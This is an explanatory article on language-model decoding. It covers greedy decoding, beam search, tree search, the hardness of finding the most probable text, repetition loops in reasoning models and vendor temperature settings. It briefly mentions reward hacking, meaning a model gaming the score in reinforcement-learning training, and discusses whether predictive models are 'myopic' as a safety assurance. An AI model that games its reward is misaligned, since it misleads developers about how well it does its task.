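# Greedy, beam and tree decoding: maximizing the next token or the whole text

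## How next-token probabilities become text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. By itself it writes nothing. A second procedure, the decoder, turns those probabilities into text. In the simplest case it picks one piece, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until the text is complete. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of such procedures, use the word "decoding" for everything between the model's output distributions and the finished sequence, including the choice of single pieces and the search over many. (Part of some neural networks also goes by the name "decoder". That is a different thing.)

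Greedy decoding, beam search and tree search are all decoders. They differ in whether they try to maximize the probability of the next token or some score of the whole text.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers choose the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, a method from file compression that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) applies it to the string *abcababc*. The most common pair is *ab*, and replacing it with *d* gives *dcddc*. The most common pair is then *dc*, and replacing it with *e* gives *ede*, which has three symbols instead of eight. On a large collection of English text, the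 same procedure produces tens of thousands of tokens, and the most common words each get their own token.

The prompt and the tokens produced so far make up the prefix. For any prefix, the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers can be negative and need not sum to 1, so a last step, the softmax function, raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. The resulting positive values sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. The vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of the text, so the model also gives a probability to stopping at every step.

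Suppose the prefix is "The forecast for tomorrow is" and, to keep the example small, only four tokens can follow it. The last two columns are explained below.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability (base 2) | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | −1 | 0.727 |
| sun | 1/4 | −2 | 0.182 |
| snow | 1/8 | −3 | 0.045 |
| fog | 1/8 | −3 | 0.045 |

If developers have trained the model only on existing text, these probabilities estimate how often each token follows such a prefix in text of that kind. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that a probability of 0.7 is an estimated frequency of a token, not a degree of belief in a statement. A false sentence can be very probable if people often write it or similar sentences.

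### The probability of a whole text

A next-token distribution covers a single step. The chain rule of probability extends it to texts of any length: take the probability of the first token, multiply by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For three tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, with the bar standing for "given":

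P(a, b, c | prefix) = P(a | prefix) × P(b | prefix, a) × P(c | prefix, a, b)

This factorization is exact for every probability distribution over texts, so the next-token distributions for all possible prefixes together determine the probability of every text.

Suppose the forecast continues "rain by noon", and the model gives "rain" a probability of 1/2, then "by" 1/4, then "noon" 1/8. The whole continuation has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64. Such products shrink quickly, and adding a token can never make a text more probable, because each new factor is at most 1. People therefore work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the ranking of texts the same. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, "rain by noon" has a log-probability of −1 − 2 − 3 = −6.

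Dropping the minus sign from the sum of the logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives 2 bits per token in the example. Raising 2 to that power gives 4, the perplexity of the text under the model. Aboulalaâ describes perplexity as an effective branching factor. Averaged over this text, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens at each step. Many authors use natural logarithms and powers of *e*, which give the same perplexity. Among texts of equal length, the most probable one has the lowest perplexity.

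The entropy of a distribution is the average of its tokens' negative log-probabilities, weighted by each token's probability. For the four tokens in the table, that is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely tokens would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens, and a distribution with all the probability on one token has an entropy of 0.

The chain rule makes it easy to score a given text, since a text of a hundred tokens takes only a hundred next-token distributions. Finding the best-scoring text is much harder. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are by Aboulalaâ's count roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of that length, far too many for any computer to score.

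### What the decoder decides

Next-token probabilities alone do not determine which text comes out. The network produces the same distribution whenever the prefix and parameters are the same, so when two identical prompts produce different answers, the usual cause is a random draw in the decoder. Aboulalaâ argues that a model does not supply a "best" word, and that selecting one is "a separate decision problem" with its own standard of success.

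The most direct way to choose the next token is to sample it, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. In the forecast example, the decoder picks "rain" half the time. If the decoder samples every token this way, without changing the model's probabilities, the result is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts, so "rain by noon" turns up once in 64 runs on average. Sampling one token at a time therefore samples whole texts correctly, but choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text.

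Temperature is a setting, T, that reshapes each next-token distribution before the decoder draws a token. The decoder raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, it squares each probability before rescaling, which gives the last column of the table. The probability of "rain" rises from 0.5 to 0.727, and the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to about 1.19. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution instead.

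Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, without a random draw. Sampling approaches the same behavior as the temperature approaches zero. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the same number of top-scoring results. The score is usually the log-probability, often with a correction for length. Tree search explores branching continuations and uses scores found deeper in the tree to choose among the branches. Those scores can be the model's own probabilities or come from another source, such as a program that checks whether a piece of code runs.

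Chat assistants mostly choose tokens by sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and the norm is now sampling with a temperature and a cut-off that removes the least likely tokens. Without the cut-off, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one (the chance of avoiding them all is below one in a million), and the model then has to continue from that mistake. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, reports a temperature of 0.6 and a cut-off that keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes to cover 95% of the probability. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings used in those products. Some developers have also stopped letting programmers control these settings. According to OpenRouter's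 *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model accepts requests that specify a temperature but silently ignores the value.

### Base models and outcome-trained models

The probabilities a decoder uses depend on how the developer trained the network. A base model has been through pretraining only. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters on a huge amount of existing text (about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, as Baptista and colleagues note) to raise the log-probability of each actual next token, given the tokens before it. By the chain rule, these terms add up to the log-probabilities of whole passages, so fitting every next token is the same task as fitting the distribution over whole texts. The model generates no text during this stage, and its prefixes always come from the training text.

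An outcome-trained model goes through a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which it does generate. It produces complete outputs, a scoring procedure gives each of them a number called the reward, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In the common form that Baptista and colleagues set out, where the reward approximates human preferences, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution to this problem has a simple shape:

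new probability of a text ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

If two answers start out equally probable, one has reward 1 and the other reward 0, and β is 0.5, then ideal training makes the first e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the second. The reward is assigned to the complete text, but the trained network still computes a next-token distribution, so every decoder described above runs on it unchanged. However, the probabilities no longer estimate how often a token follows a prefix in existing text, and which text is most probable now depends partly on the reward.

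The leading assistants of 2026 are trained on outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from late 2025, lists reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 more loosely, as pretrained and then post-trained to be an assistant, but its system card's review of training data covers "reward hacking" (gaming the score) in reinforcement-learning environments. Arguments about what pure prediction does to a model apply primarily to base models and may not carry over to any of these products.

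### The question of the horizon

Some writers on AI safety hold that a model trained to predict is myopic about the effects of its outputs. They argue that training favours whatever fits the current token, never what that token might later bring about, and so the model does not pursue distant ends. This claim is about the network, but people use the network with a decoder, which has its own horizon. A decoder's horizon is the number of future tokens that count in the score it uses to choose the next one. Greedy decoding has a horizon of zero, and Aboulalaâ calls it "myopic" for that reason, referring only to the decoder. Beam search and tree search can choose a token because of what comes after it, so they add a longer horizon without changing the network's parameters.

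Outcome training uses a score on the complete text to shape the next-token probabilities, so that score influences even a decoder that considers only the next token. A long horizon might therefore come from the decoder, the training, or both. It is not obvious what kind of optimizer the trained model and the decoder form together, or how much of the case for myopic predictors still holds when a decoder maximizes over whole texts.

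The choice of decoder matters partly because people use facts about training to predict how a system will behave. If a model is safe in some respect because its training gave it no reason to look ahead, that assurance covers only the network, and a developer can change the decoder without retraining the network. Whether the assurance still holds depends on what the new decoder maximizes and how far ahead it looks. The decoder also visibly changes the writing. A model that produces varied prose under sampling can repeat itself under greedy decoding. If a company neither discloses the decoder's settings nor lets anyone change them, outsiders have little chance of working out which part of the system produced a given behaviour.

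## The likeliest next token and the likeliest whole text

Greedy decoding and sequence-level maximization both aim for high probability under the same model, but they maximize different quantities. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the output, and P for the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding solves a new problem at each step t:

yₜ = the token v with the largest P(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

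Sequence-level maximization solves one problem for the whole output:

y* = the complete text y with the largest P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the chain-rule product, including the probability of the end token, and the solution y* is the mode. Many papers call the search for the mode MAP ("maximum a posteriori") decoding, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) classes greedy decoding as an approximate MAP method. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) call a decoder local if it works on each next-token distribution separately and global if it targets the probability of the full text. A local method can miss the mode because each choice changes the probabilities of later tokens, so taking the largest factor at every step may not give the largest product.

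### A sum over continuations or the best of them

The next-token probability already contains information about the rest of the text. The probability of a token v equals the total probability of all complete texts that begin with it:

P(v | x) = Σ P(v z | x), summed over every continuation z

The network outputs P(v | x) as a single number without carrying out the addition. The equality follows from the rules of probability, assuming that the model eventually ends its text with probability 1. Greedy decoding therefore starts with the token whose continuations have the largest total probability, while the mode starts with the token that has the single most probable continuation, the one with the largest max_z P(v z | x).

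Greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step, can miss the likeliest whole text. Suppose every text has two letters, and the model gives "ab" a probability of 0.40, "ba" 0.32, "bb" 0.28 and "aa" 0. The first letter is "a" with probability 0.40 and "b" with probability 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60, so greedy decoding takes "b". After "b", the letter "a" has probability 0.32/0.60, or about 0.53, so greedy decoding produces "ba". The likeliest text, or mode, is "ab", which greedy decoding ruled out when it chose "b" first.

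Greedy decoding chose "b" because texts that begin with "b" have more total probability, but it ignores how that probability is spread among them. If "ba" had the whole 0.60, greedy decoding would have found the most probable text. If the texts were longer and sixty of them shared the 0.60 equally, greedy decoding would still have started with "b" and ended with a text one-fortieth as probable as the most probable one.

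The mode may not be the better answer in such cases. Suppose the model is answering a yes-or-no question, and there are sixty ways of wording "yes" with probability 0.01 each and one way of wording "no" with probability 0.40. The total probability of "yes" is 0.60, and greedy decoding returns it if all the "yes" wordings start with the same token and "no" starts with a different one. Sequence-level maximization returns "no" because it compares the probabilities of individual wordings.

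### Steering toward predictable text

Sequence-level maximization can also be written as a rule for choosing one token. The score of a token v is its own log-probability plus the best log-probability that any continuation can reach after it:

score(v) = log P(v | x) + max log P(z | x, v), with the maximum over continuations z

If there are no ties, repeatedly appending the highest-scoring token produces the mode. Greedy decoding uses only the first term of the score. The second term depends on what the model predicts after v is appended, and it is larger if some continuation is highly probable. A decoder that maximizes the probability of the whole text may therefore pick an improbable token because predictable text follows it.

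Suppose the next token is either A or B, and ten more tokens follow it. At each of those ten steps, the most likely token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.95 after B.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the best ten tokens after it | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |
| Probability of the best whole text | 0.0006 | 0.0060 |
| Score in bits | −0.7 − 10.0 = −10.7 | −6.6 − 0.7 = −7.4 |

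Greedy decoding picks A, and sampling picks A sixty times as often as B. A decoder that maximizes the probability of the whole text picks B, because B's most probable text is about ten times as probable as A's.

Which token begins the likelier text depends on the text's length. Token B starts 5.9 bits behind token A but gains about 0.93 bits with each later token, the difference between the log-probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5. B therefore overtakes A at the seventh later token. Over a few hundred tokens, even a slight advantage in predictability can outweigh a very improbable opening.

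In this argument, a token makes the rest of the text "predictable" if its single best continuation is probable, even if the average uncertainty after the token is high. For example, if a token leads half the time to one fixed sentence and otherwise to any of a million others, its best continuation still has probability 0.5, so the token scores highly. Ending the text early also improves the second term, which is one reason exact search can return strange texts.

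The preference for B comes from the decoder's objective, and it disappears if a developer runs the same network with greedy decoding or ordinary sampling. The network itself does not have to favour predictable text for the decoder to prefer B. The probability of 0.01 that the model gave B may accurately estimate how often B follows such a prefix.

### Horizons between one token and the whole text

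A family of decoders connects the two objectives. At each step, a decoder with horizon h finds the most probable string of h tokens, outputs the first token of that string, and starts again from the longer prefix:

yₜ = the first token of the h-token string w with the largest P(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The horizon h counts the token being chosen and the future tokens included in its score. Greedy decoding scores no future tokens, so it has h = 1. If h covers the whole remaining text, the decoder returns the mode. In the example with A and B, the decoder chooses A for horizons up to 7 and B for longer ones.

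Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, study a slightly larger family, which they call K_T-lookahead. Their decoder finds the most probable string of K tokens and keeps the first T before searching again. The computation required grows quickly with K. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of two contains 2.5 billion possible pairs at every step. As Baptista and colleagues point out, a decoder can reduce this number by considering only a short list of k candidates for the first token. That leaves k × 50,000 pairs, but may exclude the most probable one.

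One might expect a longer horizon to give a more probable text, or at least never a less probable one. Trauger and Tewari prove otherwise. Their construction, applied to texts of three tokens, gives these probabilities:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0.408 |
| 011 | 0.102 |
| 110 | 0.2401 |
| 111 | 0.2499 |

Greedy decoding starts with "0", which has probability 0.51, rather than "1", which has 0.49, and goes on to produce "000", the mode. A decoder with horizon 2 compares pairs of tokens. Since "11" has probability 0.49 and "00" has only 0.408, it starts with "1" and ends with "111", which has probability 0.2499. Extending the horizon from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of the result by more than a third, but with a horizon of 3 the decoder finds the mode again.

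This happens because an intermediate horizon mixes the two objectives, maximizing over the tokens inside the window and summing over everything beyond it. The pair "11" looks good because its 0.49 is the combined probability of two texts that first differ just after the window ends. Greedy decoding avoided the mistake only because the right token happened to have the largest sum. Trauger and Tewari show that for every pair of horizons shorter than the full text, there are distributions on which the shorter horizon finds the best text and the longer one misses it.

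Reconsidering more often does not always help either. Take texts of four tokens with probabilities 0.459 for "0000", 0.051 for "0022", 0.2499 for "0111" and 0.2401 for "0110". A decoder that looks two tokens ahead and keeps both picks "00" first (0.51 against 0.49 for "01") and then completes the mode, "0000". If it keeps only the first "0" and looks two tokens ahead again, the best next pair is "11", with 0.49 against 0.459 for "00", and it ends with "0111", at 0.2499. This happens because the second window includes the third token, which splits the probability of the texts starting with "00" but not of those starting with "01".

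These distributions are contrived, and a longer horizon may well help on most real prompts. But only a horizon that reaches the end of the text is guaranteed to find the likeliest whole text.

### Which decoder suits which goal

Whether a decoder should aim for the most likely whole text depends on what the user wants from the text. Trauger and Tewari frame this in terms of loss functions, which measure how bad an output is. They call a decoder consistent for a loss if its expected loss approaches the lowest possible value as the model's next-token distributions approach the true ones. This definition excludes the model's errors, so any remaining loss above the minimum comes from the decoder.

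For users who want a correct answer, they define the N-gram Hamming loss, which compares each window of N consecutive tokens in the output with the same positions in the true text and counts the windows that differ. With N = 1, this is the ordinary Hamming loss, the number of wrong tokens. If N is the length of the whole text, there is only one window, and the loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the text is exactly right and 1 otherwise.

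The expected loss is the number of windows minus the sum of the probabilities that each window is right. The best output therefore maximizes that sum. For the 0-1 loss, the sum has a single term, the probability of the text itself, so the mode minimizes the expected 0-1 loss. For smaller N, another text may be better, as the two-letter example shows:

| Output | Probability that it is exactly right | Expected number of wrong letters |
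|---|---|---|
| ab (the mode) | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| ba (greedy decoding) | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| aa | 0 | 1.28 |

The text "bb" is the best choice letter by letter, because "b" is the likelier letter in both the first position (0.60) and the second (0.40 + 0.28 = 0.68), but it is the least probable of the three texts that can occur. Greedy decoding returns a text that is neither the best choice letter by letter nor the most probable as a whole.

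Other users want new text that resembles human writing. For them, Trauger and Tewari use cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the decoder's own output distribution assigns to true texts. Cross-entropy is lowest when the decoder produces each text as often as it occurs. A deterministic decoder can produce only one text for a given prompt, so every other text has a probability of 0, and the cross-entropy is infinite whenever more than one text is possible.

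Their results, leaving ties aside, come out as follows:

| Decoder | Exactly right (0-1 loss) | Few wrong tokens (Hamming loss) | Distributed like true text (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, or any horizon shorter than the text | For some distributions | For some distributions | Only if one text is possible |
| Full horizon (the mode) | For all distributions | For some distributions | Only if one text is possible |
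| Sampling at temperature 1 | Only if uniform or deterministic | Only if uniform or deterministic | For all distributions |
| Sampling at another temperature | Only if uniform or deterministic | Only if uniform or deterministic | Only if uniform or deterministic |

Sampling at a temperature other than 1 is common, though it is almost never optimal for any of these goals. The usual reason for doing it is that real models give too much probability to poor tokens, which Trauger and Tewari's theory does not account for. Their theorem on short horizons is also weaker than one might hope, since it shows only that such a decoder is optimal exactly when its choices lead to the optimal text.

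To see how often that happens, they generated random Markov chains, simple models in which the next token depends only on the current one. The chains had up to eight possible tokens, and the texts were up to eight tokens long. Even for short texts and sharply peaked distributions, decoders that kept one token per window missed the Hamming optimum about 10% of the time. These decoders generally did better on the 0-1 loss. Rates from models this small are weak evidence of the rates to expect from a language model.

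The 0-1 loss is a strange standard for long texts because it treats an answer that differs from the true one by a comma as no better than an unrelated answer. Aboulalaâ argues that this makes maximum probability the wrong objective rather than just an imperfect one. He describes an alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples texts from the model and returns the text most similar to them on average. In the yes-or-no example, it would probably answer "yes", provided the similarity measure recognizes different wordings of the same answer.

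Even where only exact correctness counts, the argument for the mode depends on the model's probabilities being the true ones. Zenn and Geiping tested how closely probability and correctness agree, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction-following. They used Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly limited answers to 3,072 tokens.

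Across the questions in a single benchmark, answers that a model gave higher probability were usually more likely to be correct. The relation was strongest on a set of mathematics problems, and it was reversed for base models on the instruction-following test. Probability therefore helps predict which questions a model has answered correctly, but it was a poor guide to choosing an answer. When Zenn and Geiping changed a decoder's settings, the outputs almost always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Among repeated answers to the same question, they found no consistent relation between probability and correctness. This last result counts most against sequence-level maximization, because a decoder chooses among answers to one prompt. The outcome-trained models of 2026 are much larger, and the relation may be different for them.

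### How hard it is to find the mode

Trauger and Tewari give a simple argument that finding the mode can take exponential time. Suppose a decoder can only query the model for next-token probabilities, and every probability it gets back is 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Any unexamined branch could still contain a more probable token, and with it a more probable text. The decoder therefore cannot guarantee that it has found the mode until it has made at least Vᴸ − 1 queries, where L is the length of the text. With two tokens and texts of length 20, that is 1,048,575 queries.

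This bound requires no unproved assumption, but it treats the model as a black box, so a decoder that could inspect the network's parameters might find a shortcut. Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the mode is still NP-hard even when the search procedure has a full description of the model and each next-token probability is quick to compute. A method that always finds the mode in polynomial time would therefore yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

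Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Given a formula with m variables, they build a model that works like this:

1. It writes m binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The digits encode an assignment, and every assignment has probability 1/2ᵐ.
2. It checks the formula. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text.
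3. If not, the model adds one of two further tokens, each with probability 1/2, and then ends the text.

With three variables, each assignment has probability 1/8. An assignment that makes the formula true leads to a single text with probability 1/8, while any other assignment leads to two texts with probability 1/16 each. The mode therefore encodes a satisfying assignment if there is one, so anyone who could find the mode could solve SAT.

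All assignments have the same total probability and differ only in whether it stays on one text or splits between two, so their sums are equal but their maximums can differ. During the first m steps, the next-token probabilities are all 1/2, so they don't indicate which digit leads to the mode. Sampling from this model is easy, and so is checking the probability of a proposed text.

Sums over continuations can also be hard to compute. The model's ordinary output gives the sum over all continuations, but a user may need the sum over only some of them, for instance to sample a text that ends at exactly a given length. In Pachet and Roy's model, the total probability of texts with m digits followed immediately by the end token is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Computing it requires counting the formula's satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether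 one exists. Pachet and Roy suggest that this difficulty is consistent with how language models often narrowly miss a requested rhyme or syllable count.

In a simpler model such as a Markov chain, two prefixes of the same length that end in the same token give every continuation the same probability. A decoder can therefore drop the less probable prefix, and it never has to keep more prefixes than there are tokens in the vocabulary. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the mode quickly. In a large language model, the next-token distribution can depend on the whole prefix, so two different prefixes rarely give all continuations the same probabilities. Aboulalaâ notes that a model with a limited context window is technically a Markov chain too, if its state is the entire content of the window. Such a chain has far too many states for dynamic programming to be useful.

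Earlier results concern recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) showed that in general no algorithm can decide whether such a network gives at least one text a probability above a chosen threshold. For any computer program, they built a network that gives some text a probability above 0.12 exactly if the program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

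The question becomes decidable if the probabilities of all finite texts sum to 1. A procedure can then list texts and add up their probabilities. It stops when it finds a text with probability above the threshold c, or when the total exceeds 1 − c, because the remaining texts then have a combined probability below c. But it may run for an extremely long time, since no computable function of the network's size limits the length of the most probable text. If texts are limited to a length polynomial in the network's size, the problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can then approximate the highest probability arbitrarily closely. Chen and colleagues regard this as some justification for greedy decoding and beam search.

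These are all worst-case results about networks built to be difficult, and they do not show that the mode is too hard to find for a particular trained model and prompt. In *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for a condition that makes the mode easy to find. They assume that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their scores. With this and some technical assumptions, they prove that greedy decoding is optimal or nearly so, and they apply the result to the case where the score is the text's probability. They also report experiments on real data in support of the assumption.

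Taken literally, the condition is very demanding when the score is a probability. The two-letter example violates it, because the gap between "a" and "b" is 0.20 and adding "a" to both widens it to 0.32. The condition also implies that two equally probable prefixes of the same length must give every next token the same probability. In the weather forecast that began the table of next-token probabilities, "snow" and "fog" both had a probability of 1/8, so the model would have to make the same predictions after both. Real text can satisfy this only approximately. Shin and colleagues also prove results under a weaker condition, but for a decoder that looks several tokens ahead instead of greedy decoding.

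## Greedy decoding

### The procedure

Greedy decoding repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on the prefix to get a number for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Take the token with the largest number.
3. Append that token to the prefix.
4. Stop if it was the end token or if the text has reached a preset maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The decoder can skip the softmax, because converting the scores into probabilities does not change which one is largest. The same prompt gives the same text every time, except when two tokens' scores are so close that hardware rounding can change which is larger.

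The decoder never revises a choice. If the tenth token is a mistake, every later token follows a prefix that contains it. A model can write "wait, that's wrong" and start again, as reasoning models often do, but the mistaken passage stays in the prefix and still affects the probabilities of later tokens.

A greedy decoder never computes a score for the whole text. It compares each token only with the others that could follow the same prefix, then discards the probabilities, so it treats a token chosen with probability 0.95 the same as one chosen with probability 0.06. These limits apply only to the decoder. The network may still compute something about later words while it produces the probabilities for the current one.

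### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding often falls into loops, repeating the same phrase until the text reaches its maximum length. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, the model usually assigns a higher probability to repeating it again.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) reproduced this in a small network trained on walks through a graph. Each walk goes from a start node to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At the junction, an ordinary training walk jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. When one training walk in a thousand instead jumped back every time, the network's probability of jumping back again rose toward 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, it stayed roughly constant.

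Bayes' rule explains why even a perfect predictor would do this. Counting only the jumps at the junction, the numbers come out like this:

| Jumps back so far | Chance that the walk is a pure loop | Probability of another jump back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.71 |
| 9 | 98% | 0.99 |

A text that has already repeated itself nine times will probably do so again, so the model's growing confidence in another repetition is justified when a person wrote the text. The inference fails here because the decoder itself produced the repetitions.

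Suppose that at one point in a phrase, the token that continues the repetition has probability 0.4 on the first pass, then 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and is the most probable token each time. A decoder that samples has an 18% chance of still repeating after four passes, while greedy decoding is certain to still be repeating. Greedy decoding can leave the loop only if another token becomes the most probable. This happens occasionally because the prefix grows with every pass, and some of the walks in the graph experiment did escape. But if a model uses only a fixed number of preceding tokens, greedy decoding will repeat the same choices forever once the contents of that window recur exactly.

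### Decoders that never stop

Without a maximum length, greedy decoding may produce an endless text even if the model gives endless texts a total probability of zero. For example, a model might give the end token a probability of 0.1 and the word "very" a probability of 0.9 at every step. The probability that a sampled text has not ended after 100 tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and it approaches zero as the length increases. Greedy decoding picks "very" every time, so it never stops and produces a text whose probability is zero.

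Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proved in 2020 that a recurrent network can generate text without ever stopping under greedy decoding, beam search and the usual forms of sampling with a cut-off. A cut-off causes this if it removes the end token at every step. Greedy decoding stops only when the end token is the most probable token, so it will always stop if the end token's probability eventually rises above 1/2.

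### Looping in reasoning models

Researchers noticed repetitive output early in the development of neural text generation. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2019, calling it "neural text degeneration" and showing that beam search and low-temperature sampling can produce generic and repetitive text. According to Pipis and colleagues, the problem eased as models grew and developers trained them on better instruction-following examples, then returned with reasoning models. These models learn from long chains of thought full of restating, backtracking and starting over, so they can easily slip into a cycle.

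Pipis and colleagues ran nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. Some of the results for greedy decoding were:

| Model | Responses that loop |
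|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 76% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, trained on QwQ-32B's output | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger ones.

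OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from QwQ-32B's output but loops more often. If it had learned QwQ-32B's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in what a model has learned. In one case, they cut off a response by the smaller model just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it, also with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B did not get stuck and made substantial progress on the problem. Since the prefix and decoding method were the same, the difference must come from the models' next-token probabilities.

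The graph experiment suggests how such errors lead to loops. The network could not learn which of the five branches leads to the goal, so training pushed it to divide the remaining probability of 0.7 equally among them. Each branch gets 0.14, while the jump back to the start, which is easy to learn, keeps its 0.3. The branches together are more than twice as probable as the jump, but greedy decoding compares single tokens and so picks the jump. In general, if the easy step has probability p and the network cannot distinguish between the n other steps, each of them gets (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding then takes the easy step whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which for p = 0.3 means three or more other steps.

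With greedy decoding, the trained network reached the goal in 5.48% of walks, well below the 20% it would get by choosing branches at random. In a variant where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, sampling at temperature 1 raised accuracy to about 72%, but those walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because randomness breaks the loop without making the right step more probable.

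Loops also appeared when there was nothing hard to learn. In another version, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and went back to the start only after reaching a wrong end. The network learned nearly equal probabilities, but it tended to assign slightly higher ones to the same branches from one visit to the junction to the next. Greedy decoding kept returning to those branches and reached the goal in 44% of walks, while sampling reached it in about 99%. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to small errors that persist over time. Perfect learning would not have helped either, because the five branches would be exactly tied and a decoder with a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick the same one on every visit. When the researchers changed the training walks so that each visited branch became less probable by 0.1, greedy decoding reached the goal every time and never tried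 a branch twice.

Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well a toy graph represents a real chain of thought. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, and they could check the effect of reinforcement learning in only one family, Microsoft's Phi-4, where a small amount of it left the rate of looping about the same. The best public evidence on the much larger outcome-trained models of 2026 is what their developers tell customers.

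### What developers advise

Developers of reasoning models generally advise against greedy decoding, and several no longer allow it. *Quickstart*, Qwen's guide to its open-weight Qwen3 models, says "DO NOT use greedy decoding" for thinking mode, because it can cause endless repetition and worse performance. It recommends a temperature of 0.6 instead. For some models it also suggests a presence penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, though a high setting can make a model mix languages. PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, quotes the model card of the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as suggesting a higher temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks with thinking switched off.

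Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives similar advice for a proprietary model. It strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may lead to looping or worse results, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The later Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any temperature that a programmer sets, according to Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells programmers to delete the setting from their code.

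Anthropic has done much the same. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default, but give no reason for the change. The OpenRouter guide mentioned earlier says the value is ignored for Sonnet 5, so the result may depend on whether a request goes through an intermediary. Users have reported restrictions on OpenAI's models too. The forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that allows GPT-5 mini only a temperature of 1, and a table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting other values when its reasoning is off.

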